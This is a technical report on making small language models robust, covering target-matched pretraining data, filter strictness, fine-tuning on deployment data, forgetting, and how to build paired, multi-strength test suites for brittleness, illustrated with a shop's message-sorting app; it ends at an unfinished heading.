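Matching reduced compute much more for some tests than for others. In Nemotron-CC, it cut the compute needed for ARC-Easy, a science test, by a factor of 10 compared with unfiltered text. For WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to, the factor was only 1.8. This is probably because science facts are concentrated in certain documents that a filter can find, while pronouns appear in most documents.

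### The cost of a narrow target

The researchers also matched data to each of the ten tests separately. The next table shows some results for 7-billion-parameter models trained on 140 billion tokens. In Lambada, a model must predict the missing last word of a passage.

| Data matched to | Lambada | MMLU | ARC-Easy | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.2 | 27.4 | 72.3 | 56.0 |
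| Lambada | 75.5 | 26.2 | 63.7 | 52.1 |
| MMLU | 59.2 | 53.0 | 78.6 | 56.9 |
| All ten tests | 74.0 | 48.9 | 79.7 | 62.3 |

The model matched to Lambada scored 75.5 on Lambada and 26.2 on MMLU. Matching barely lowered its MMLU score, since the unfiltered model scored only 27.4, and both scores are close to guessing. The loss was larger on ARC-Easy, where the Lambada model scored 8.6 points lower than the unfiltered one. The model matched to MMLU lost 12 points on Lambada.

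Matching to all ten tests at once avoided most of these losses, but only on those ten. In the 1.4-trillion-token runs, the model matched to the ten tests scored 44.2 on 39 other tests, the same as the unfiltered model, even though matching had saved almost four-fifths of the compute on the ten. DCLM-Baseline scored 46.3 on the 39 tests, and a BETR model matched to them scored 46.4. With Nemotron-CC, matching to the ten tests did help on the other 39, where the model scored 48.5, compared with 45.0 for no filtering and 50.4 for DCLM-Baseline.

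A broad target transferred better. The model matched to the 39 varied tests scored 65.0 on the ten standard ones, about the same as DCLM-Baseline, and with Nemotron-CC it did slightly better (66.6 against 65.9). Variety seems to help, because performance on the ten standard tests barely changed as the researchers went from one target test to five, then improved steadily as they added more.

Matching the data to a broad target still hurt performance on some tasks. On PIQA, a test of practical knowledge about physical objects, the model matched to the 39 tests needed at least twice as much compute as one trained on unfiltered data to reach the same accuracy. Presumably the filter removed text that helps with PIQA because few of the 39 tests required that kind of text.

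Kim and colleagues tried BETR on their own models and saw the same trade-off. BETR raised accuracy on the seven target tests and lowered the average on the other four. Their word-based filter avoided that loss, so matching doesn't always make a model worse on other tests. The effect depends largely on what the selection method removes along with the irrelevant text.

### How strict the filter should be

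A strict filter gives a model more relevant but less varied text. BETR's developers compared filtering rates of 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% on Nemotron-CC, where the rate is the share of the collection's tokens that they kept. The best rate rose with training compute. They summarize the result as an increase from 3% at $10^{20}$ FLOPs to 30% at $10^{23}$, but their fitted formula is

$$F = 4 \times 10^{-5} \times C^{0.25},$$

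where $F$ is the best rate in percent and $C$ is the training compute in FLOPs. A thousandfold increase in compute multiplies this rate by only 5.6, which would turn 3% into about 17%.

The two statements differ because the researchers tested only four rates. The formula gives 4% at $10^{20}$ FLOPs and about 22% at $10^{23}$, and the nearest tested rates were 3% and 30%. The 22% figure is also an extrapolation, since the largest models in the fit were trained with about $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs. With DCLM-RefinedWeb, the exponent was 0.14, so the best rate rose more slowly.

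| Training compute (FLOPs) | Best rate, Nemotron-CC | Best rate, DCLM-RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{20}$ | 4% | 4% |
| $10^{21}$ | 7% | 5% |
| $10^{22}$ | 13% | 7% |
| $10^{23}$ | 22% | 10% |

Model size and training length rose together in these fits, so this isn't necessarily a rule about model size. A further analysis separated the two by keeping the model at 6.6 billion parameters and varying only the amount of text. The best rate then grew in proportion to $D^{0.13}$, where $D$ is the number of training tokens, so ten times as much text raised it by only about a third.

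A rough calculation suggests that size has the larger effect. In the main fit, parameters and tokens each grew roughly with the square root of compute. If their effects on the best rate multiply, the two exponents must average 0.25, so an exponent of 0.13 for training length leaves about 0.37 for size. A model ten times as large would then do best with a rate about 2.3 times as high. The exponent for length comes from a single model size, so the exact number is unreliable.

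The distinction matters for small models because developers train them for so long. Liquid AI trained its models of about 1 billion parameters with roughly $1.7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs. At that scale, the formula based on compute would mean keeping about 26% of the collection, while the separate exponents for model size and training length would mean keeping about 10%. Both figures lie well outside the range of the experiments.

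Strict filtering may in principle be best for a small model, but there may not be enough well-matched text to train it. The top 10% of Nemotron-CC holds 630 billion tokens, so training on 28 trillion would repeat it about 44 times. The filtering formula in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't account for this repetition. When Grangier and colleagues limited their general collection to 120 billion tokens, the matched model's training text was repeated 22.5 times on average, and the benefit of matching disappeared late in training.

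Other experiments fit the idea that small models with modest training need strict filters. Kim and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 70 billion tokens from a large web collection, using filters that kept between 20% and 100% of it. Accuracy on the target tests rose with each stricter filter.

A larger model can also do well on selected data when training is short. Kim and colleagues continued training a partly trained 30-billion-parameter model, using a filtered version of the web text in its usual mix. After 200 billion tokens, it scored 74.3% on MMLU, compared with 75.6% after about 2 trillion tokens of the usual mix. They report no run on 200 billion unfiltered tokens, so it is unclear how much of this efficiency came from the filter.

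### When poor data helps

A large model may not need filtered data if it is trained for long enough. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions, which kept from about half of the text down to about 2%. They trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the text many times, and measured the loss on three collections of cleaner text.

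The unfiltered sample gave the worst results at low compute but the best at high compute, where it beat all five filters for models with 330 million parameters or more. After 100 billion tokens of training, a model with 15 million parameters still did better with four of the five filters than with the unfiltered sample, with no sign that this would change. One of those four filters only kept pages that a classifier recognized as English. Larger models could evidently learn something useful even from the pages that filter discarded.

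Mohri and colleagues then added extra web pages with their words shuffled. This made the 15-million-parameter model worse. With long enough training, it made a 330-million-parameter model better, except with the largest amount of shuffled text, eight times the size of the original sample. A shuffled page still shows which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris". Random strings of letters carry no such information, but they also did less harm to larger models.

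Their explanation resembles Huang and colleagues' account of rare tasks. In a simplified mathematical model, a network with room for every task can learn the useless ones without getting worse at the useful ones. A smaller network can't learn them all, so irrelevant data leaves less room for the useful tasks.

Despite these results, filtering can still help small models, and even most large ones. The more text there is to filter, the more training it takes for unfiltered data to produce a better model than filtered data. For a model with 80 million parameters, this crossover disappeared as the sample grew to 10 billion tokens. For the full archive of 240 trillion tokens, the researchers project a crossover at about $10^{30}$ FLOPs, some 2,000 times the compute they cite for the largest training runs.

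Irrelevant data is different from data that contradicts the target. Enough pages saying that Copenhagen is the capital of France would presumably teach a model of any size the wrong answer. Mohri and colleagues checked pages related to four MMLU subjects and found that at least ten times as many supported the right answer as contradicted it. A company whose rules differ from common practice might find a less favorable ratio, and could have more reason to remove conflicting text than irrelevant text.

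### When the target moves

All of these methods assume that the target sample represents the inputs the model will receive later. None of the studies matched a model to one period's requests and then tested it on the next period's. Nor did they test whether matching makes a model less sensitive to typos or prompt format. Matching reduces the distribution shift, but a model that performs better as a result could be just as brittle as before if the inputs shift again.

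A matched model could even be more exposed to distribution shift. Grangier and colleagues compared a model matched to medical papers with an unmatched one. The matched model had lower perplexity on 97.3% of the medical texts but higher perplexity on 95.9% of the general web texts. Kim and colleagues describe their gains as an upper bound for a known target and don't expect the same benefit on unseen targets.

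In the two-task example, a developer could prepare for a change in use by training on some data from both tasks. Suppose the developer expects only task B and trains a network of width 3 on B alone. Its loss on B is 0.103, but if half of the requests turn out to be A, its loss rises to 0.783. If A instead made up slightly more than 10% of the training data, the network would learn A's strongest feature in place of B's third. Its loss would then be 0.214 on B alone and 0.339 on the half-and-half mix.

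Hedging against a change in the target raises the loss by 0.11 if the target stays the same and lowers it by 0.44 if the target changes, so it lowers the expected loss whenever the chance of that change is above 20%. Real models won't follow these numbers, but the BETR experiments showed a similar tradeoff, with broader targets leading to somewhat lower accuracy on the ten standard tests and better results on the other 39.

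Developers could test how long the benefit of matching lasts by training two small models of the same size with the same compute, one on data matched to a single month's requests and one on unmatched data. They could then compare the two on requests from each of the following months. If the matched model's lead shrank quickly, a looser filter or a broader target would be safer.

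## Does fine-tuning on deployment data make a small model robust?

Fine-tuning an already trained small model on examples from its intended use can make it better at that use than a much larger model. The gains partly carry over to similar inputs but shrink or disappear on less similar ones. Fine-tuning also takes far less compute than matched pretraining. In the medical study below, it took about two hours per model on one GPU.

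### A medical test on unseen data

Ferrazzi, Franzin and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs for Medical NLP*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on about 5,500 Italian medical examples. The examples covered 14 tasks, such as finding disease names in drug leaflets, filling in forms from clinical notes and answering exam questions. On new examples of these tasks, the tuned Qwen3 1.7B averaged 63.9 out of 100, while an untuned Qwen3 32B with four worked examples in its prompt averaged 54.7. The best Llama and Gemma models also beat the 32B model, but only the Qwen3 1.7B results passed a 95% significance test.

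On six data sets that the researchers kept out of training, Qwen3 32B averaged 61.7, well ahead of the tuned Qwen (39.3) and Llama (35.9) models. The researchers report an average of 31.4 for Gemma, but its six published scores average 34.4, so 31.4 is probably a misprint.

The next table separates the unseen data into three sets of exam questions and three sets of texts in which the model had to find medical terms. Before tuning, each model got four worked examples and software that forced its answers into a valid format, but after tuning it got neither.

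| Model | Tuned tasks, before | Tuned tasks, after | Unseen exams, before | Unseen exams, after | Unseen term-finding, before | Unseen term-finding, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 24.2 | 59.4 | 29.5 | 29.1 | 25.6 | 39.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 17.3 | 59.0 | 29.6 | 29.5 | 18.3 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 36.8 | 63.9 | 41.9 | 34.0 | 24.6 | 44.6 |

All of the improvement on unseen data came from finding terms, and it was larger when the new task was closer to the training task. Scores rose by about 25 points on average when the models searched new clinical notes for a familiar kind of term, and by about 11 when they searched psychiatric records for cognitive symptoms, a kind of term absent from the training data.

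Fine-tuning didn't improve scores on unseen exams, even though the training data included 434 exam questions. Qwen's score fell by 8 points, but this may not reflect lost knowledge, because the untuned Qwen averaged 34.5 on the same exams without the formatting software, about the same as the tuned model.

The comparison with the 32B model exaggerates the small models' weakness somewhat. The large model's prompt contained four examples from each unseen data set, while the tuned models saw none. Half of the unseen data also consisted of exam questions, the only type of task on which the 32B model had beaten the tuned models from the start.

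Ferrazzi and colleagues also tried further pretraining on medical text before fine-tuning, including almost 2 million records from one hospital's emergency department. The extra pretraining lowered the average score of five of the six models, although it helped the Gemma model in the table. The tests used mostly case reports, drug leaflets and exams, so the results don't show whether the hospital records would help with that hospital's own notes.

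### What carries over to new graphs and directions

Computer-generated questions give researchers more control over what is new to the model. In *Generalization Boundaries of Fine-Tuned Small Language Models for Graph Structural Inference*, Podstawski (2026) fine-tuned three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters to estimate 12 properties of graphs (networks of points joined by lines), such as the number of triangles. The training graphs had 20 to 30 points and came from families that differ in how the generator places the lines.

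The models tuned on two graph families still ranked graphs from a third family well. The correlation between the estimated and true rankings was 0.89 to 0.96, compared with at least 0.98 on familiar graphs. Their estimates of the exact values transferred less well, explaining 47 to 80% of the variation in the true values, down from about 97%.

Those results come from prompts that grouped each point's neighbors together. When the prompts used a plain list of lines instead, the share of variation explained fell as low as 6%. On graphs with up to 150 points, Qwen2.5 3B kept a rank correlation of about 0.85, while Llama 3.2 3B dropped to 0.57 at one size.

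Some of this transfer may be easier than it looks. Every prompt included the number of points and the number of lines, and simple arithmetic on them gives two of the 12 properties (the density and the average number of lines per point).

*Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (Andreakis, Blackwell and colleagues, 2026) used 5,760 questions about compass directions. For example, a person walking south along the east shore of a lake has the lake to the west, while a person on the east shore of an island has the sea to the east. Gemma 3 1B initially answered 4.4% of the questions correctly, less than the 12.5% expected from guessing.

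The researchers then fine-tuned it on different parts of the test and measured its accuracy on what they had left out.

| Left out of training | Accuracy on those questions |
|---|---|
| Two verbs, including "unicycling" | 100% |
| The subject "she" | 100% |
| All questions about roads | 100% |
| All questions with one of the eight answers | 93.9% |
| Everything except the simplest lake questions | 58.7% |
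| All questions mentioning north-east or south-west | 33.3% |

The model trained only on the simplest lake questions could handle new vocabulary but not a new rule. It did almost perfectly on other lakes, parks and roads, but got every island question wrong because it had learned to reverse the direction of the shore, a shortcut that works for lakes but not islands.

Changes to the prompt could also undo much of the benefit of fine-tuning. A version trained without the usual instructions scored 63% when tested without them and 34% when tested with them. A version trained and tested with the instructions scored 81%.

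A later version of the model answered all 5,760 questions correctly. Andreakis and colleagues achieved this by finding the types of question the model had failed and adding paraphrases of them to the training data. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would answer questions that nobody anticipated. Each result also comes from a single training run.

### Tuning and prompting at equal size

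A developer could instead leave the model unchanged and put examples in its prompt. Earlier studies, including Awadalla and colleagues' work on question answering, suggested that prompted models are more robust to new data than fine-tuned ones. But many such studies compared large prompted models with small fine-tuned ones, such as GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and RoBERTa-large (350 million).

Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, corrected for this by using the same models, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and the same 16 examples for fine-tuning and in-context learning. They had the models learn to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on HANS, a dataset that detects reliance on words shared by the two sentences.

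For one of the training sets, fine-tuning beat prompting on HANS by 12 points at 6.7 billion parameters and by 11 at 13 billion, but prompting was 2 points better at 30 billion. Below 3 billion, the gap was at most 3 points, largely because neither method worked well. The prompted 30-billion-parameter model scored 11 points higher than the fine-tuned 125-million-parameter one, mostly because of the difference in size.

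More examples improved the smallest tuned models on familiar data but not on HANS. The choice of checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, also mattered. Only the largest models did well on HANS when Mosbach and colleagues chose the checkpoint that did best on familiar data, but some smaller models also did well when they chose by HANS scores. A developer should therefore keep some examples from a different source than the training data for choosing a checkpoint. About 50 were enough in a test with a 13-billion-parameter model.

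*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with invented languages, which the models could not have seen. It tested 18 models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. Fine-tuning did better than prompting on new strings from the training language. On other languages the two methods did equally well, and both succeeded only when the new language closely resembled the training language. Ghosh and colleagues argue that prompting did better in some earlier studies because those studies trained the fine-tuned models too briefly.

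In *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, Raja and Vats (2025) found a much larger advantage for tuning with very small models. They gave three versions of GPT-2 five labeled film reviews each. The prompted models classified 49 to 54% of new reviews correctly, about the same as guessing, while the tuned models classified 82 to 87% correctly. Changing the labels from "positive" and "negative" to "good" and "bad" hurt the prompted models but not the tuned ones. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the tuned models were classifiers that picked one of two outputs and didn't have to write the label.

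On compass directions, Gemma 3 1B scored 11% with 16 examples in the prompt, 20% with 400, and 100% after tuning on about 4,500. At this size, tuning usually works better than prompting on the intended task. On unfamiliar data, the controlled comparisons show no general advantage for prompting.

### Forgetting and general data

Fine-tuning can damage abilities that the new data doesn't exercise, much as narrow data matching did in the BETR experiments. Andreakis and colleagues tested 11 of their fine-tuned Gemma models on general questions. Accuracy fell from 68.9% to between 50.1% and 61.2% on ARC-Easy, and from 35.2% to between 27.0% and 30.8% on the harder ARC-Challenge.

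The researchers call the losses minor, but random guessing scores about 25% on ARC-Challenge, so the models lost 43% to 81% of their above-chance accuracy. The version with the perfect score on directions was not among the 11. It trained on over 100,000 examples, while the others trained on at most about 5,000, so it may have forgotten more.

Smaller models seem to forget more during fine-tuning. *TurtleAI* (2026) reports that Qwen2-VL models tuned to write drawing programs got worse at general coding, and that the 7B model declined more than the 72B model. Long pretraining may add to the problem, since Springer and colleagues found that it can make a 1B model harder to fine-tune.

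A simple remedy is to mix some general text into the tuning data. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text. Their formula for the loss on general text after tuning is

$$L_{\text{after}} = L_{\text{before}} + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\bigl((1+Bp)N\bigr)^{\alpha}} + E,$$

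where $D$ is the number of different tuning tokens, $N$ the number of parameters and $p$ the share of general text in the tuning mix. The other letters are constants fitted to each kind of text. More tuning data increases forgetting, while a larger model reduces it. Adding general text has the same effect in the formula as multiplying the model's size by $1+Bp$.

By Bethune and colleagues' formula, with the constants for research papers, tuning on 30 million tokens would raise the loss on general text by about 0.7 for the smallest model and 0.1 for the largest. If 1% of the tuning mix were general text, the increases would be about 0.2 and 0.07. Bethune and colleagues conclude that 1% is enough to prevent forgetting, but by their formula the smallest model would still forget a noticeable amount. Adding general text barely affected the loss on the target text, and sometimes lowered it when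 tuning data was scarce.

The experiments used each model's original pretraining data. If that data is unavailable, a public web collection might work instead. Another option is Marek and colleagues' method of training on text the model generated itself, but this requires spare capacity, which a small model may lack.

### Varied phrasing and stable answers

General text protects old abilities but doesn't teach a model to give the same answer when a user rephrases a question. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* compares ways to train this consistency into Llama and Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. It trains the models on 48 data sets and tests them on 11 others.

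The simplest method was to train on several phrasings of each instruction (about five on average) in random order. This raised the average score by 1.4 to 4.1 points over training on a single phrasing. Extra phrasings generally helped, but each one added less than the last. Average scores improved more reliably than stability did, and the result on a question could still depend heavily on its wording.

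A likely reason is that different phrasings pull the model's parameters in different directions. In Llama 3.2 1B, at least two phrasings pushed in opposite directions on 57% of parameters. The thesis proposes merging the updates in three steps:

1. Calculate a separate update for each phrasing and discard the smallest 20% of its values.
2. For each parameter, add up the remaining values to find which direction has more total weight.
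3. Average only the values that point in that direction.

Suppose three phrasings give updates of +3, +2 and −1 for the same parameter. Ordinary training would use the average, about +1.3, while the merged update is +2.5.

Merging roughly halved the variation across phrasings in the two small models, which have 0.6 and 1 billion parameters. The measure counted only questions that a model could answer in at least one phrasing. Merging lowered accuracy somewhat in the Llama model but not in the Qwen model. It had no clear advantage in the 8-billion-parameter models. Size may not be the reason, because those models were tuned with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters.

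Directly rewarding consistency was less reliable. One method penalized a model when its output probabilities differed between phrasings. In the Llama models, this made the probabilities more alike on the training tasks but not on new ones. On both Qwen models, the method did worse than training on a single phrasing. A stable answer can also be wrong. In one of six examples that the thesis examines closely, the merged model answered every phrasing incorrectly.

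Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning may help models handle unfamiliar material. In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026), it improved results on familiar and unfamiliar DNA, RNA and protein problems, with the largest gains on the unfamiliar ones.

### Where a deployment sample comes from

All of these methods depend on examples that resemble real use. Logs of real requests are the most direct source, but they only record how people use the current system. Suppose 10% of the requests people want to make are about medication, but people have stopped making four in five of these requests after getting bad answers. Medication then makes up only about 2% of the logs, and a developer who matches the training data to those proportions will include few examples from the area where the model most needs improvement.

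Privacy measures can also change the data. The emergency records in the Italian study had placeholders where real notes have patients' names and phone numbers. Logs also need correct answers. If the developer uses the old model's answers, the new model will learn the old model's mistakes.

A pilot with a small group before release can reveal requests that aren't in the logs. But volunteers may be more patient or more skilled with technology than later users, and a short pilot will miss rare requests. A type of request that makes up 1% of use has about a 5% chance of not appearing in a sample of 300.

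Simulated users, usually other language models playing a role, can produce thousands of requests before anyone has used the product. They are useful for rare cases and extra phrasings. But the developer has to guess how common each kind of request will be, and simulated requests may be cleaner and more complete than what a hurried person types. A reasonable approach is to base the mix of requests on logs or a pilot, use simulation to fill known gaps, and check the result against real requests from people whose data was not used in training.

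### When use drifts

Even a good sample of deployment data goes out of date. The most direct response is to fine-tune again on newer requests. Fine-tuning only on the latest requests could overwrite what the model learned from older ones, so it is safer to restart from the original model and fine-tune it on a mix of old and new requests, plus a little general text.

If the new requests mainly need new facts, the system can retrieve relevant documents and put them in the prompt. On one exam in the Italian study, an untuned Qwen3 1.7B answered 36% of the questions correctly on its own and 76% when each question came with relevant context from experts. This is a best case, because a real search may return the wrong document. Retrieval also won't necessarily help a model that has learned the wrong rule, as with the islands.

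Another option is to pass unusual inputs to a larger model. The benefit can be estimated from the Italian results. If $u$ is the share of unfamiliar inputs, the tuned Qwen3 1.7B would score $63.9 - 24.6u$ on average and Qwen3 32B would score $54.7 + 7.0u$. The small model would score higher when fewer than about 29% of inputs are unfamiliar. This estimate is rough because the familiar and unfamiliar tests covered different mixes of tasks, and the large model's score depends on having four relevant examples in each prompt.

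If 20% of inputs were unfamiliar, the small model alone would score 59.0 and the large one 56.1. Sending the unfamiliar inputs to the large model and the rest to the small one would raise the score to 63.5. A filter that caught only 70% of the unfamiliar inputs and wrongly sent 10% of the familiar ones to the large model would still raise it to 61.4.

Recognizing unfamiliar inputs is difficult. A model's confidence is an uncertain guide, since a model that has learned a shortcut may be confident when it is wrong. The system could instead measure how closely each input resembles the tuning examples, but this may not separate an island question from a lake question, because the two look much alike. On a phone, passing an input to a larger model usually requires an internet connection and sends the user's text off the device.

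## How should a test suite be built to expose brittleness?

To expose brittleness, a test suite should present each item in its ordinary form and in altered forms that users are likely to produce, then count how often the model's result changes. For example, an online kitchen equipment shop might give its staff a phone app in which a compressed model with 3 billion parameters sorts customers' messages under six labels (delivery, returns, payment, faulty goods, product questions and safety) and drafts replies.

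### Expected use and likely shifts

The developer starts by writing down what the model will receive and what the app will do with its output. Suppose most messages are in English and have 20 to 150 words, one in ten quotes an earlier conversation below it, and one in a hundred reports a danger, such as a sparking kettle. The app reads the label automatically, so a label in the wrong format is as bad as a wrong label. Some mistakes are also more serious than others. A delivery question filed under payment wastes a minute, but a safety report filed under returns could leave other customers using a dangerous kettle.

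The next step is to list how real messages are likely to differ from the model's training data. A pilot or a log of past messages is a better source for this than the developer's imagination. The shop's list might be:

- typos and missing punctuation
- dictated text, with wrong words that sound like the right ones
- long quoted conversations
- products and return rules that are newer than the training data
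- messages in French
- several requests in one message

A change in the mix of messages, such as a week of safety reports after a recall, requires no new test items. The developer can estimate its effect by giving more weight to the results for safety messages.

### Pairs that differ in one way

Each altered message needs an unaltered version for comparison. Without one, a low score on French messages might only mean that the French customers asked harder questions. The two versions should differ in only one way and have the same right answer. This is hard to achieve, as the larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic showed.

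Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, ran a small paired test of this kind. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, both compressed to 4 bits, answered about 300 questions each from ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, then answered the same questions paraphrased by the other model. Accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points, although some answers went from wrong to right.

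The paraphrases were the weak point because the automatic checks did not test their meaning. The checks rejected a paraphrase if it was empty, identical to the original or much too short, but some of the paraphrases added or left out information. When a question's paraphrases repeatedly failed the checks, the original question was used instead, which would hide part of any drop in performance.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as graders, points out that a paraphrase changes what is being measured if it adds a criterion. Rewording the shop's messages can also change their meaning. "My kettle arrived dented" and "my kettle arrived broken" belong under the same label but may need different replies. Someone who hasn't seen the original should label each reworded message, and the developer should drop or correct any pair whose labels disagree.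 For typos that a program inserts, checking a sample is probably enough.

### Several strengths of each shift

Testing a shift at only one strength can make the wrong model look more robust. The best demonstration comes from image models. In *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) added ten levels of noise to pictures of handwritten digits. They trained networks on clean and very slightly noisy pictures, using the ordinary method and more than 20 others meant to improve robustness.

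The table shows accuracy at three neighboring noise levels. The small network has about 0.37 million parameters and the large one about 25 million. Mixup trains a network on blends of two pictures, and spectral decoupling discourages extreme outputs. Each figure is the average accuracy of the three networks, out of 20, that did best at level 4.

| Network and training method | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
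|---|---|---|---|
| Small, ordinary | 77.8 | 47.7 | 26.5 |
| Small, Mixup | 93.2 | 84.1 | 69.2 |
| Large, ordinary | 97.4 | 84.0 | 54.8 |
| Large, spectral decoupling | 97.8 | 92.4 | 76.5 |
| Large, Mixup | 85.4 | 49.2 | 26.6 |

The two best large networks look equally robust at level 4 but are 22 points apart at level 6. The small network with Mixup trails the ordinary large one by 4 points at level 4, matches it at level 5 and leads by 14 at level 6. That lead is uncertain because the three large networks varied a lot at level 6, but testing only level 4 would have given no sign of it. Larger networks were more robust than small ones with ordinary training, but less robust with Mixup.

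These are small image networks, so the numbers don't carry over to language models, but the precaution takes little effort. The shop's developer could put typos in 2%, 10% and 30% of words, and quote conversations of 100, 500 and 2,000 words. If a model's score falls slowly and then collapses, the app needs to limit the model's inputs, for example by removing all but the latest message.

### Combined shifts

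A hurried customer may make typos and also leave a long conversation quoted below the message. Romanou and colleagues found that a second change usually lowered accuracy further, so the suite should include some combinations. Testing all of them is impractical, because six shifts at three strengths give 18 altered versions of a message when applied one at a time, but 135 when applied in pairs. The developer can test just the few pairs that occur most often in the pilot, at medium strength.

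To see whether two shifts make each other worse, the developer can compare the combined score with what the separate losses predict. Suppose the model sorts 92% of clean messages correctly, 90% of those with typos and 80% of those with quoted conversations. Its odds of a right answer are 11.5, 9 and 4. If each shift reduces the odds by the same proportion whether or not the other is present, the odds for both together are

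$$11.5 \times \frac{9}{11.5} \times \frac{4}{11.5} \approx 3.1,$$

or a score of about 76%. A score of 60% on the combination would mean that the shifts compound, and that testing them separately had understated the risk.

### How many messages, and how many versions of each?

About 300 different messages are enough to detect a 5-point drop four times out of five, if the shift changes the outcome for 10% of messages. Detecting a 3-point drop takes about 860. A random sample of 300 would contain only about three safety reports, so the developer should collect at least 100 of those separately and weight them by their actual share of messages in the overall average. Even with a perfect score on 100 safety reports, the true failure rate could be up to 3%.

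Making more versions of the same few messages is easier than collecting new ones, but it adds much less information. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the difference using GSM-Symbolic problems and a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, keeping the number of problems at 100 and changing only how many templates they came from. The table shows how much the score varied between draws of 100 problems. The last column shows how often a standard 95% confidence interval, which treats the problems as independent, contained the score on the full set.

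| Templates | Versions of each | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Intervals containing the full-set score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 | 99% |
| 50 | 2 | 3.9 | 92% |
| 20 | 5 | 6.6 | 69% |
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 51% |

The reason is that a model that fails one version of a problem usually fails the others. If $\rho$ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between the original problems, then $N$ originals in $V$ versions each are worth about

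$$\frac{NV}{1+(V-1)\rho}$$

independent problems. Qiu estimated $\rho$ at 0.74, so ten templates in ten versions are worth about 13 independent problems. As $V$ grows, the value approaches $N/\rho$, which is 13.5. A million versions of ten templates would therefore add almost nothing to ten versions.

With the same $\rho$, testing five typo versions of each of the shop's 300 messages would take five times as many runs as testing one version of each, but would be only as precise as testing one version of 379 messages. The shop's $\rho$ may well be different. In Qiu's tests, a pilot with 15 original questions was enough to predict how much precision concentrated designs would lose, once the calculation accounted for the limited pool of templates.

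The instructions that the app sends with every message are another source of variation. Messing's formula for planning a test, in simplified form, is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{both}}}{NV} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}}{NVR},$$

where $N$ is now the number of messages, $V$ the number of wordings of the instructions and $R$ the number of repeats. The four variances come from differences between messages, differences between wordings, wordings that suit some messages better than others, and chance. More wordings do nothing to the first term, and more messages do nothing to the second.

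On MMLU, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and the wording of the prompt for under 3%. The most efficient plan was to add new questions until they ran out, and only then add wordings. Asking each question three times instead gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large. The shop will use one set of instructions, so its developer mainly needs several wordings when choosing between models, to avoid picking a model that happens to suit the first draft of the instructions.

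A reasonable suite for the shop has 300 messages. Each is run twice in its clean form, once in each of 18 altered versions and once in each of four combinations, for a total of 7,200 runs. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026) reports that LFM2.5-2.6B takes 8 seconds per run on an iPhone 17 Pro with a prompt of about 1,000 tokens. At that speed, the whole suite would take 16 hours on one phone.

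### Unseen messages and the model that ships

Developers fix the failures they see, and the test then no longer measures how the model handles unexpected inputs. Andreakis and colleagues' perfect score on compass directions came from this kind of fixing. The shop's developer should therefore set some messages aside, use them only for the final decision before a release, and then replace them with newer ones.

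All versions of a message have to stay on the same side of that divide. Qiu first separated his pilot problems from his test problems within each difficulty level, and found that 28 to 37 original questions had ended up on both sides, with a version from one level in the pilot and a version from another in the test. This barely changed his results, but it could inflate the score of a model that had trained on one version and was tested on another. Messages from the same customer or conversation should stay together too.

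The final test should use the compressed model and the software that customers will get. Liquid AI's *Introducing Pipette*, which presents tools for testing models on devices, treats the model, its compression, the software that runs it and the device as one system. Artificial Analysis lists faults unrelated to the model's parameters, such as settings that silently divide the space available for text. In the shop's app, a fault like that would cut off long conversations, and the developer might blame the model.

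Liquid AI measures speed and memory on phones, but its published quality scores come from running the same compressed models on data-center chips. This is a sensible way to save time. The shop's developer could also use data-center chips for most of the 7,200 runs, then repeat the 300 clean messages and the longest conversations on a real phone to check that the answers match.

### What to report

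The following results are invented, but they show what a useful report contains. They cover the sorting task, with 300 messages at one strength of each shift. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Version | Score | Points lost | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Messages that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.0 | | | | |
| Clean, repeated | 91.7 | 0.3 (1.0) | 5 | 4 | 3% |
| Typos | 90.0 | 2.0 (1.6) | 15 | 9 | 8% |
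| Quoted conversation | 80.0 | 12.0 (2.2) | 42 | 6 | 16% |
| Two requests | 85.0 | 7.0 (1.7) | 24 | 3 | 9% |
| French | 86.0 | 6.0 (2.1) | 30 | 12 | 14% |

The loss from typos could be due to chance, since it is little more than one standard error. But typos changed the outcome for 8% of messages, compared with 3% for repetition alone, so they probably do make the model less predictable. The loss in French may reflect weaker French instead of brittleness, in which case the remedy would be different training data or a larger model. Reporting only the average of the four altered versions (85.3) would hide these differences.

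#### Average or worst case?

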